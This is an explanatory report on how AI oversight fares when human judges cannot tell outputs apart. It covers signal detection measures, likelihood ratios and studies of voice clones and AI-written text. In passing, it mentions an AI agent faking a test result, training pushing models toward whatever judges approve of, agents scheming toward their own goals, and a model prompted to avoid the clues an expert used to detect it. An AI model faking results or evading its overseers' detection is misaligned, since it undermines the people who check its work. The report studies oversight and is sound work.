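# How oversight of AI should adapt when human judges cannot tell outputs apart

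## What does it mean that a judge cannot tell outputs apart?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what AI systems produce and stepping in when it is wrong or dangerous. Software does part of this work. Much of the rest is done by a judge, who examines an output and gives a verdict. The judge may be a lay person, an expert, a group or another AI model. (This report calls a judge who presides over a court a trial judge.) This assumes that the judge can perceive the difference that matters, such as the difference between a sound proof and a flawed one, or between a person's voice and a copy of it.

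In some fields that presumption no longer holds. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts of urology papers, 15 by the papers' human authors and 45 by AI models working from the same studies. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts. Those who felt sure were right no more often than those who did not, and they hardly agreed with one another about which abstracts were AI-written. The same is becoming true of voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones can sound as real as human speakers. But "cannot tell apart" covers several failures that call for different remedies.

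### Where the verdicts go

During training, developers show a judge two answers to the same prompt and record the judge's choice as a preference label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many of these labels to train a second model to predict what judges prefer, then train the AI system to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers get the labels from an AI model instead of people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both sources as unstable, because human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle. A label from either source is useful only if the judge recognized which answer was better, rather than which was longer or more agreeable.

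Before a model is released, evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves. A biologist who reads a model's answer about a pathogen has to tell whether the steps would work in a laboratory, and someone who reads the log of an AI agent's programming session has to notice if the agent faked a test result.

Once the system is in use, people review its outputs as they arrive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. Its running example is a senior radiologist who audits the results of a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The audit works only if the relevant information reaches the radiologist, who must then notice the cue in it and interpret that cue correctly. The EU's AI Act depends on people being able to do this. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025),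 Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations deploying them to assign oversight to people with the necessary skill. Even when both requirements are met, the person overseeing the system can still fail to notice a cue.

Researchers are developing scalable oversight methods, which let weaker judges supervise more capable systems. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight at every stage still ultimately depends on human judgement.

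### Origin, identity and quality

A judge may face an origin question (did an AI make this?), an identity question (whose voice or work is this?), or a quality question (is this correct, safe, or better than the alternative?). A judge who fails at one of these may still succeed at another.

Suppose a caller using a clone of a doctor's voice tells a patient to take ten grams of paracetamol a day. A nurse listening in may take the voice for the doctor's own and not suspect that software produced it. The nurse would be wrong about both the speaker's identity and the voice's origin, but would still know that the dose is dangerous. Conversely, someone who asks a chatbot a hard question knows where the answer came from but may have no idea whether it is right.

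Experiments also show that the questions are distinct. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners seldom mistook one real speaker for another with a similar voice, but took a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, expert graders scored medical-school answers against a rubric and then guessed whether a student or an AI had written them. They guessed right in 36 of 68 cases, or 53%. They could still mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, as examiners do with anonymous scripts.

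It is more worrying when judges cannot tell good outputs from bad ones than when they cannot tell where the outputs came from. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed lay readers answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. The readers identified the source correctly 50 to 53% of the time, no better than chance. Four physicians had already graded the model's answers and put 44% of them in the low-accuracy group, so trained readers could detect a difference in quality. The lay readers rated those low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them. Labeling the model's answers would not have shown these readers which ones were inaccurate and could harm them if followed.

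People also use their impression of quality to guess a text's origin, but it is a poor clue. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, asked 144 students at Japanese universities to rate haiku and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. The students credited humans with the poems they found fluent and poetic, but their ratings did not predict whether the attribution was correct. Haiku are a narrow case, but the urologists' ratings of quality likewise had little to do with whether they identified the author correctly. So a finding that judges cannot spot AI text does not show whether they can grade it.

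### Sensitivity and response bias

Discrimination is the ability to respond differently to two things that differ. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a strict account of what it means to lack this ability. A judge's perception sorts inputs into classes, and two inputs in the same class look identical to that judge, so any verdict based on perception must be the same for both. Discrimination is necessary for judging well but not sufficient, because a judge may perceive a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

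Human judges are rarely so clear-cut. They do somewhat better than chance, and signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, measures how much better. Take a listener who must say "AI" or "real". Saying "AI" of a clone is a hit, and saying "AI" of a real voice is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who says "AI" equally often of clones and of real voices has a d′ of 0. Response bias is the judge's leaning towards one answer, whatever the sensitivity. A common measure of it is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is positive when the judge is reluctant to say "AI".

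Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment called 60.8% of voice clones AI and 67.4% of real voices real, so the false-alarm rate was 32.6%. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.73 and a c of about 0.09, which means the listeners had some sensitivity, but not much, and leaned slightly towards answering "real".

Percentages of correct answers can hide how well a judge tells outputs apart. A judge who called every abstract AI would catch all the AI abstracts but have no sensitivity. The urologists called 49.3% of the AI abstracts AI, about what coin-tossing would give, but they did the same for only 37.6% of the human abstracts. Their d′ was therefore about 0.30, with a bias towards answering "human". For abstracts by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hit rate fell to 40.0% and d′ to about 0.06, which is close to zero. These figures are rough because there were only eight readers.

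A judge's leaning and sensitivity need different remedies. New instructions or different penalties for the two errors can shift the leaning, but sensitivity improves only if the judge gets more information or learns to use information better. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to decisions that people make with AI help, where similar overall performance can hide different thresholds for accepting evidence and therefore different patterns of error.

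### How far should a verdict move anyone?

A bare "AI" or "real" leaves out how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists increasingly report strength as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. A likelihood ratio of 100 for "same speaker" means that the properties of two recordings are 100 times more probable if one person made both than if two people did. It does not mean that the odds are 100 to 1 that one person made both. Those odds depend also on what was known beforehand:

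posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A listener's verdict is evidence, and the likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the average listener above, that is 0.608 / 0.326, or about 1.9. If one call in a hundred uses a clone, the prior odds of a clone are 1 to 99, and an "AI" verdict raises them to 1.9 to 99, which is still a probability under 2%. An instrument (an automatic system that measures the output and reports a score or a ratio) that returned a ratio of 100 for the same call would raise the odds to 100 to 99, or roughly even. Those odds would easily justify hanging up and ringing back, but they would still be weak grounds for accusing the caller.

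All this works only if the stated ratio deserves belief. Calibration is the property that stated strengths of evidence match how often they prove right. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, scores calibration and discrimination together, using cases with known answers. In the form that van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give for any pair of hypotheses, it is, for same-source and different-source pairs,

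Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

where LR is the stated ratio in favour of "same source". Imagine someone who starts from even odds, believes the judge completely and then learns the truth. Each logarithm is the size of that person's surprise, in bits. A perfect judge scores 0. A judge who always answers 1, and so says nothing, scores 1, and a judge who scores above 1 is worse than silence.

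Suppose three judges are each right on 90% of same-source pairs and 90% of different-source pairs. They differ only in the strength they state for either answer, which is always 9 for the first judge, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third. The two averages are equal by symmetry, so a judge who states strength S scores 0.9 × log₂(1 + 1/S) + 0.1 × log₂(1 + S).

| Stated strength | Cost of a right answer (bits) | Cost of a wrong answer (bits) | Cllr |
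|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.152 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.66 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 1.00 |

All three judges have the same d′, about 2.56, and no response bias. The judge who says 9 is calibrated, because 90% divided by 10% is 9. The judge who says 1,000 is right just as often but, because of overconfidence alone, scores no better than a judge who says nothing. At a stated strength of 10,000, the score would worsen to 1.33. Understating the strength also worsens the score. A fourth judge with the same accuracy who always said 2 would score 0.68, the same as the judge who says 100.

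van Lierop and colleagues describe how to split the score into a part due to poor discrimination and a part due to poor calibration. In the example the first part is 0.47 for everyone, and the second is 0, 0.21 and 0.53. The second part is repairable. Anyone who knows the third judge's record can read each "1,000" as "9" and get the full value back, but only a test on known answers reveals the record.

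The score, Cllr, weighs the two kinds of error equally, which an overseer may not want if one of them lets a dangerous output through. A single value also means little outside the cases that produced it. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated forensic systems and could not establish what counts as a good Cllr. Within speaker recognition alone, the values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98.

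### Why voices, and where the comparison breaks down

Research on voices suits these measures well, because whoever assembles the recordings knows who is speaking. In *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 61 speakers. The conditions copied those of a real case, in which one recording was a telephone call with babble in the background and the other was an interview in an echoing room. They could play the same pairs of clips to lay listeners and an automatic system, and score both by Cllr. Other researchers have compared forensic practitioners with such systems.

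An organisation choosing between its reviewers' impressions and an instrument faces the same decision as courts that must compare voices. Common law admits expert testimony only if it can help the jury or trial judge reach a decision they could not reach unaided, so a voice-comparison system must be more accurate than they are at comparing voices by ear. Most courts have judged this by common sense, without data. In *United States v Arce-Lopez* (2013), the court refused expert voice evidence because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. In the English case *R v Flynn* (2008), specialists had declared the recordings too poor to compare. The Court of Appeal ruled that the trial court should not have admitted police officers' identifications, partly because of that poor quality, but still thought that jurors might attempt the comparison. Basu and colleagues find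 this curious, with good reason. They do have a stake in the question, because their study tests their own laboratory's system and one of them, Geoffrey Morrison, has presented such a system's output in court. However, they have published the clips.

Voice tasks differ most from oversight in the kind of question judges answer. Voice tasks concern identity and origin, which were settled facts when the recording was made. Oversight mostly concerns quality, for which there may be no answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working towards goals of its own. Experts disagree about judgements like that. Without an answer key, we can't calculate a hit rate, so we can't calculate d′ or Cllr either. Where a key does exist, as with a planted bug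 or a drug dose, the same calculations apply.

Results from voice research will not transfer directly to AI oversight, and they could overstate or understate how well judges would do with AI outputs. The recorded speakers were not trying to fool anyone, whereas training pushes an AI system towards whatever its judges approve of, which suggests that voice results overstate judges' ability. On the other hand, they may understate it, because a listener has only two 15-second clips to go on, while a code reviewer can also run the code.

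## How well can people identify a voice or hear that it is synthetic?

Most people can recognise a friend from a few words on the telephone. Telling whether two recordings of strangers come from the same person is much harder, and researchers treat it as a separate ability. Courts and security staff usually need this second ability because they seldom know the speaker. With a good voice clone, listeners must also judge whether the speech is synthetic, because the voice may match a person's perfectly even though that person never spoke the words.

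### Matching the voices of strangers

Basu and colleagues recruited listeners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They wanted to know how well a trial judge would do, so they accepted only people with a degree. Each listener heard 61 pairs of clips, because a pilot with 122 pairs had worn people out. In 31 pairs both clips were of the same speaker, and in the other 30 they were of different speakers. Every clip lasted about 15 seconds, and every speaker was a man with an Australian accent. The clips in each same-speaker pair came from sessions about a week or more apart.

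The researchers asked each listener to complete a sentence stating how many times more likely the properties of the voices were if one man had made both recordings than if two men had, or the reverse. Listeners therefore gave likelihood ratios, as the automatic system did, rather than answering "same" or "different". The instructions deliberately suggested no numbers.

After exclusions for failed attention checks or the wrong language background, 169 listeners remained: 53 from Australia, 61 from North America and 55 Spanish speakers. None of them beat the system, which scored 0.42 on a scale where lower is better; the best listener scored 0.51. A total of 104 listeners scored 1 or worse (30 Australians, 33 North Americans and 41 Spanish speakers), which means that their numbers, taken at face value, were no more informative than no answer. Every listener also got fewer answers right than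 the system, which was correct 87% of the time.

Cllr penalises badly chosen numbers as well as wrong answers, so the listeners' poor scores do not show that most people can hardly hear the difference between two strangers. One listener entered 100 almost every time and scored 2.29, while another always entered 2 and scored 0.93. The formula implies that both were right about 66% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of pair. They could tell the voices apart equally well, but the first was far too confident. Someone who always enters 100 has to be right 85% of the time just to score 1, which is nearly as often as the system was right.

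More of the listeners were too cautious. The median Australian's ratios for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs were about a fifth as far apart as the system's, compared with about a sixth for North Americans and a seventh for Spanish speakers. Some listeners repeatedly answered 1. Even the best listener was too cautious about same-speaker pairs.

Listeners also leaned towards "different speaker". Of the 169 listeners, 155 gave ratios that favoured that answer more than the system's did, and the typical listener's ratios in favour of "same" were a little over half the system's. The system may have leaned slightly towards "same speaker" on these pairs, but not by enough to explain the gap.

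Basu and colleagues suspected that the recording conditions were misleading listeners. The same man sounds different on a noisy telephone line and in an echoing room, and a listener might think the difference is in his voice. In 2023 they tested this with new listeners and 58 of the pairs. They warned one group beforehand that the recording conditions would make the voices sound more different than they were, and gave other groups the clean studio originals of the same speech.

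The warning did not reduce listeners' tendency to answer "different". Clean recordings made them more accurate, but the tendency was at least as strong as before. So bad audio does not explain it, and nobody has yet shown what does. One possible explanation is that people underestimate how much a single voice varies. In a series of experiments by Nadine Lavan and other researchers, which Basu and colleagues cite, people sorted 30 short, clean clips into piles by speaker. The clips came from only two speakers, but the median number of piles ranged from 4 to 14, depending on the pair.

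In a criminal trial, a tendency to answer "different" would usually help the defendant. Basu and colleagues warn against counting on it to offset the opposite tendency, which comes from hearing a voice while looking at the person accused of being the speaker. Their listeners knew nothing about any case, so the experiments cannot show which tendency would be stronger.

The listeners were also poor judges of their own ability. Basu and colleagues asked them beforehand what percentage of pairs they expected to get right. Most Australians guessed too high, some by a long way. Among North Americans and Spanish speakers, some guessed too high and others too low. The guesses were too erratic to identify the reliable listeners. After the task, 26 of the 53 Australians and 32 of the 61 North Americans rated themselves worse at identifying speakers than they had before, even though nobody had told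 them how they had done.

Part of the overconfidence may have come from expecting better recordings. One participant in a variant of the experiment wrote that, as a juror, they would "immediately throw out this evidence", and that they had overestimated themselves only because nobody had described the recordings. They had predicted a score of 80% and got 72%, with a Cllr of 0.84, which was better than most participants'. Someone who feels lost may still be doing fairly well, so an overseer can't use reviewers' confidence, or their lack of it, in place of a test.

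### How far these results hold

One of the paper's reviewers objected that the listeners had no training, might not have understood what a likelihood ratio was, and should have had their answers calibrated before being compared with a calibrated machine. Basu and colleagues replied that trial judges get no training in comparing voices and nobody calibrates their impressions, so untrained, uncalibrated performance was what mattered. This answers their legal question well, but it is less useful to an organisation that could calibrate its reviewers and wants to know what it would gain.

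*Eliciting and evaluating likelihood ratios for speaker recognition by human listeners* (Hughes, Llamas and Kettig, 2022) reports two experiments at the University of York in which 81 people heard pairs of ten-second clips of young men with a standard southern English accent. Listeners gave ratings rather than likelihood ratios. They rated how typical the first voice was of its accent, how similar the second voice was to the first, and whether the two belonged to one person. The researchers tried several ways of combining all the listeners' ratings for each pair, and calibrated the results on other pairs with known answers. The best combination scored 0.69, compared with 0.26 for an automatic system on the same pairs.

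*Human and automatic voice comparison with regionally variable speech samples* (Hughes, Llamas and Kettig, 2025) repeated this with 896 listeners and 120 pairs, adding speakers from Newcastle and Middlesbrough. The listeners' pooled and calibrated judgments scored 0.75, and the system scored 0.48.

| Experiment | Listeners' score (Cllr) | System's score (Cllr) |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, recordings as in a real case | 0.51 (best individual) | 0.42 |
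| Basu and colleagues, clean recordings | 0.23 (best individual) | 0.10 |
| Hughes and colleagues, one accent | 0.69 (pooled, best method) | 0.26 |
| Hughes and colleagues, three accents | 0.75 (pooled) | 0.48 |

The rows use different clips, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The reviewer was partly right, because ordinary listeners' answers do provide information once they are pooled and calibrated. Much of the listeners' apparent inability to tell voices apart in the first experiment was probably due to poorly calibrated answers. But they still do much worse than the system, and calibration is not always enough. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ramos and colleagues, using pairs chosen for their difficulty, in which pooled listeners scored 1 even after calibration.

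Pooling listeners' results also hides large differences between them. In the 2022 experiment, Hughes and colleagues measured each listener's equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where misses and false alarms are equally common. The rates ranged from 13.3% to 66.7%. The best and worst listeners had both rated their familiarity with the accent above 90 out of 100.

In the larger experiment, 58 of the 896 listeners had an equal error rate of zero. When Hughes and colleagues pooled only those 58, their score improved to 0.42, close to the system's 0.37 on the same pairs, and combining them with the system gave 0.28. This result is less impressive than it looks, because each person heard only three same-speaker pairs and five different-speaker pairs. Someone rating at random has a 1 in 56 chance of placing all three same-speaker pairs above the other five, so about 16 of 896 people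 would get a perfect record by guessing. The researchers also measured the 58 on the same answers used to select them, and they acknowledge that this was an after-the-fact analysis. They looked for a way to identify good listeners in advance, but age, gender, background and success in other rounds of the experiment did not predict who they were.

Many of the online volunteers also probably took less care than a trial judge would, as Basu and colleagues concede. They argue that the best performers must have been both conscientious and good at the task, and that there is no reason to expect judges in general to do better than these listeners. This seems right. If anything, 0.51 overstates the best listener's ability, because the top score among 169 people is partly luck. But the argument supports only the claim that no listener beat the system. Careless volunteers would increase the number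 who scored 1 or worse, so that figure may well overstate how many careful listeners would do that badly.

Geoffrey Morrison directs Forensic Evaluation Ltd, which charges clients for voice comparisons and for court testimony, including testimony on how well laypeople identify speakers. His co-author Philip Weber has worked for the company as a contractor. They declare these financial interests in the paper. The York experiments are more reassuring than the declaration, because they used a different maker's system and different speakers, and that system also outperformed the listeners.

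Basu and colleagues conclude that trial judges should rely exclusively on a validated system rather than compare voices themselves. Listeners who could see the system's ratio for each pair improved, but none scored better than the system alone. Hughes and colleagues are more interested in what listeners hear that the system misses. On pairs that set a strong Newcastle accent against a strong Middlesbrough one, the pooled listeners scored 0.35 and the system 0.28, where lower is better, and the two together scored 0.21. Listeners seem to notice a telltale vowel and decide at once that the speakers can't be the same man. When the accents were less marked, the listeners did much worse, scoring 1.17. Over the whole set of pairs, adding the listeners to the system did not help.

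Very short clips are the clearest exception to the system's lead. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Park and colleagues with two-second clips, in which 65 listeners had a combined equal error rate of 30.6%, against 36.5% for the system. That system was an older type, but in 2020 Afshan and colleagues tested the same general kind of system as Basu and colleagues on three-second clips, and 30 listeners still did better, with error rates of 7.0% against 14.4% for read speech and 15.1% against 19.9% for conversation. When one clip was read and the other conversational, the listeners and the system did about equally well. The system summarises measurements from the whole clip, and three seconds presumably give it too little data. Basu and colleagues think it reasonable to extend their conclusion to other recording conditions, but it would be wiser to test that first for clips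 as short as a voicemail of a few words.

### Hearing that a voice is synthetic

All of those recordings were of real people. Barrington and colleagues tested how well listeners judge identity when one of the voices is a clone. They used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 Americans, each from just two recorded responses. Then they played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the two voices had the same identity, without telling them that some of the voices were artificial.

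The median listener said "same" every time when comparing two real clips of one person, and on 83.3% of trials when comparing a real clip with a clone of the same person. For real clips of two people whose voices a computer had matched for similarity, the figure was 11.1%. Ratios between these medians are only rough, but by them a listener is about nine times as likely to hear the same person when the caller is genuine as when the caller is a similar-sounding stranger, and only about 1.2 times as likely as when the caller is a clone. Checking a voice by ear therefore works quite well against human impostors but is nearly worthless against clones.

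Listeners did far better with real voices in this experiment than in the Australian one, and showed no sign of favouring the answer "different". The clips were clean, which helps, and background sound may have helped too. The speakers had recorded themselves through a web page, presumably each with one microphone in one room, so two clips of the same person probably shared a background as well as a voice. Basu and colleagues ruled this out by taking their clips from separate sessions.

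After hearing two examples of each kind, a further 300 listeners heard clips one at a time and said whether each was real or AI-generated. Their sensitivity was low, with a d′ of about 0.73. The share of listeners who did no better than chance was 21.0% on the AI clips and 9.7% on the real clips, but these percentages partly reflect a tendency to favor one answer over the other.

Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how real voices sounded rather than to judge them human or synthetic. Studies of AI-generated faces had found that people take some of them for human more often than they do photographs of actual humans, an effect called hyperrealism. Lavan and colleagues found no such effect for voices on average, but some clones sounded more real than the person they copied, and others sounded much less real. They offer this variation as an observation, not a formal analysis, because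 it rests on a single short clip of each voice. If it holds up, listeners would do worse than chance when asked whether one of the more real-sounding clones was human.

The title of Queen Mary University of London's press release, *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*, makes a stronger claim than the paper's title. Listeners can still pick out many individual fakes even when AI and human voices have the same average rating. The release also reports that listeners found the AI voices more dominant than the human ones and some of them more trustworthy, which is a problem for anyone who judges callers by how trustworthy they sound.

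The largest experiment is a public game. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 verdicts from 1,768 players on clips that were half real and half the work of 138 speech-generating systems. After each verdict the game revealed the right answer. Müller and other researchers had run the same game in 2021 with 472 players and 13 systems, which allowed a comparison across about four years of progress in synthetic speech. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.)

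Players spotted about the same share of fakes in 2021 (72.9%) and 2026 (71.2%), but the share of real clips they recognised fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

Signal detection theory gives a different reading. Players called 27.3% of the real clips fake in 2021 and 35.9% in 2026, so for 2021

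d′ = z(0.729) − z(0.273) = 0.61 + 0.60 = 1.21

and for 2026

d′ = z(0.712) − z(0.359) = 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92

| Clips | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | Leaning (c) | Likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 13 systems | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 | 2.7 |
| 2026, 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 | 2.0 |
| 2026, commercial systems only | 61.3% | 35.9% | 0.65 | 0.04 | 1.7 |

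The players became more suspicious, since a negative c means a leaning towards "fake", but the larger change was a fall in their sensitivity. With the sensitivity of 2021, players who called 35.9% of real clips fake would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but these players caught only 71.2%. The share of fakes caught stayed steady because the two changes happened to cancel out.

Müller and Choong want media-literacy campaigns to tackle excessive suspicion as well as teach people to detect fakes. If such a campaign brought the share of real recordings mistaken for fakes back down to 27.3%, and sensitivity stayed at its 2026 level, the share of fakes that people caught would drop to about 62%.

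These figures have several limitations. They pool thousands of verdicts, and when some players favor answering "fake" and others "real", a pooled d′ is usually lower than a typical individual's. The players chose to take part, and the game presented difficult systems more often than easy ones. Most importantly, the clips changed between the two rounds. Players in 2026 heard newer fakes, so sensitivity may have dropped only because the task got harder. Some of the real clips were also new, since one collection that supplied them dates from 2022. If the new recordings sounded odder, players would have called more of them fake even if they trusted speech in general as much as before. Separating these explanations would require playing the 2021 clips to people today.

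Players' success depended heavily on which system made the fake. They caught 76.8% of the clips from flow-matching models, a recent family, and 75.4% from an older design, but only 65.9% from systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, and 61.3% from commercial services. Using the overall false-alarm rate, the commercial clips give a d′ of about 0.65, close to the 0.73 from the ElevenLabs clones. The two experiments had different listeners, clips and procedures, so their agreement is some evidence that unaided listeners have a d′ of roughly this size for the synthetic speech they are most likely to meet. An automatic detector run alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time.

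Listeners' bias towards answering "real" or "fake" is much less consistent. Barrington and colleagues' listeners leaned slightly towards "real", while the 2026 players leaned slightly towards "fake". The bias probably depends on what people expect to hear. The players had come to a website to look for fakes, unlike most people answering the phone.

### Language, sound quality and familiar voices

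Knowing the language helps people match voices. Three quarters of the Spanish speakers in Basu and colleagues' experiment scored 1 or worse, against just over half of each English-speaking group. Knowing the accent helped too, though less: nine Australians did better than the best North American. In the York study, pooled listeners also did better on Newcastle voices (0.70), which most British people have heard on television, than on the less familiar accent of Middlesbrough (0.84). The system did worst on the Newcastle voices, at 0.71, so for once the listeners matched it, although this result rests on only 15 speakers.

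Knowing the language seems to help little in detecting synthetic speech. Native English speakers had no significant advantage in the 2026 game, where all the clips were in English, although they had done better than others in 2021. Age made no difference in 2026. Players who gave their own computer skills the highest rating had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Perhaps the signs of a synthetic voice are more in its sound than in its words. But people who choose to play an English listening game probably know the language well, so this is a much weaker test than playing Australian voices to listeners in Chile.

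Better sound helps people, and it helped the automatic system more. With clean recordings, the best Australian listener in the 2023 experiment made only two mistakes in 58 pairs and had a Cllr of 0.23. The system made one mistake, and its Cllr was much lower, at 0.10, because its estimates of the strength of the evidence were also better. In Barrington and colleagues' study of synthetic speech, listeners were more accurate on longer clips, and on people reading from a script than on people talking freely. The clips averaged about five seconds and had the full frequency range of a good recording. A telephone line removes much of that range, and quite possibly some of the flaws that gave the clones away. If so, people would detect clones in an actual scam call less well than the d′ of 0.73 suggests.

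None of this shows how well people can judge voices they know. Listeners are relatively good at recognising familiar speakers, but this may not protect them from a clone. A mother may notice that a copy of her son's voice gets his habits of speech wrong, or she may recognise the voice so quickly that she never thinks to question it. The evidence on this is limited. Barrington and colleagues cite work by Groh and colleagues on fabricated political speeches, in which people who heard only the sound did better than chance, though worse than those who also saw the video. Barrington and colleagues point out that politicians are a special case because they have famous voices and a peculiar way of talking.

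The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) describes a study of a familiar voice, now under way in Britain. Members of the public will compare real recordings of the actor with a licensed replica made by ElevenLabs, while the researchers look for features of speech that distinguish the replica from the real voice. The university had no findings to report when it announced the project in August 2026. The results will cover only one voice, which people know from the cinema, and may not apply to a relative's voice on a bad phone line.

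## Do experts, training or groups do better than lay judges?

An organisation whose reviewers do little better than guessing can hire experts, train its reviewers, or combine several people's answers. Any of these can help, but experts do better mainly where they have been able to learn from known answers, and groups do better than individuals only if their members make different mistakes.

### Fingerprints and voices

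Fingerprint examiners see things that other people miss. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) compared 36 examiners from Australian police forces, who had 16 years' experience on average, with 36 people who had none. Everyone judged the same 48 pairs of prints. In half, both prints came from the same finger. For the other half, the researchers searched a national database of about 67 million prints for the closest match from a different finger, so these pairs were very misleading. Participants had 20 seconds for each of the first 44 pairs and unlimited time for the last four.

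| Judges | Same-finger pairs called "same" | Different-finger pairs called "same" | d′ | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners, 20 seconds | 71% | 8.5% | 1.93 | 0.41 |
| Novices, 20 seconds | 71% | 50% | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| Examiners, no time limit | 85% | 2.8% | 2.95 | 0.44 |
| Novices, no time limit | 76% | 60% | 0.45 | −0.48 |

(The last two columns follow from the percentages. A negative c here means a leaning towards "same".)

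With 20 seconds to look, the examiners recognised no more true matches than the novices did, but they were better at rejecting near misses. A test with only true matches would therefore have shown no benefit from expertise. Extra time helped the examiners much more than it helped the novices, presumably because the examiners knew what to look for.

The evidence on voice experts is older and thinner. Basu and colleagues describe two studies that compared automatic systems with forensic practitioners who combine trained listening with acoustic measurement. The practitioners made errors at the same rate as the system in the study by Schwartz and colleagues, and at a lower rate in the one by Saeidi and van Leeuwen. In similar tests, lay listeners did worse than automatic systems, even when researchers pooled the listeners' answers.

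This suggests that phonetic training helps, but it doesn't show that a trained ear could match a current system. The tests came from evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2010 and 2012, and speaker-recognition technology has improved a lot since. In the 2010 round, the organisers chose different-speaker pairs that earlier automatic systems had got wrong, which put the machines at a disadvantage, and most participants judged only 15 pairs. The practitioners also took measurements, so they weren't relying on unaided judgement.

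### People who know what AI text looks like

The urologists who could barely recognise AI-written abstracts were experts in urology, but recognising AI text is a separate skill, and some people are very good at it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested freelancers on non-fiction articles from American publications, mixed with articles that a language model had written to the same headlines. The first five readers had varied backgrounds. Four of them rarely used language models or never used them for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with habits like the fifth reader's, and all four did about as well.

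On the first batch of 60 articles, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The other four readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 52%, a d′ of about 0.1. Yet these four rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the frequent users. They tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused.

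Five people are a small sample, and the models they faced (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro) are now well behind the frontier. The study also shows how an expert can fail when the models change. One of the five caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 16.7% when the researchers switched to o1-pro. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the experts had listed, and the same reader caught none of the 30. The reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and nobody told the reader that the new model used both.

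Those results concern origin, whereas Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked about quality, which is closer to what most overseers need to judge. They had AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with MFA training, who were also the writers but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

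In one condition, the researchers gave the models instructions and examples. In the other, they first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on one author's complete works.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
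| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. For example, their ratio of 8.16 for trained readers' judgements of style corresponds to the 74% in the table. This ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. The "instructions only" percentages above are calculated from the published ratios.

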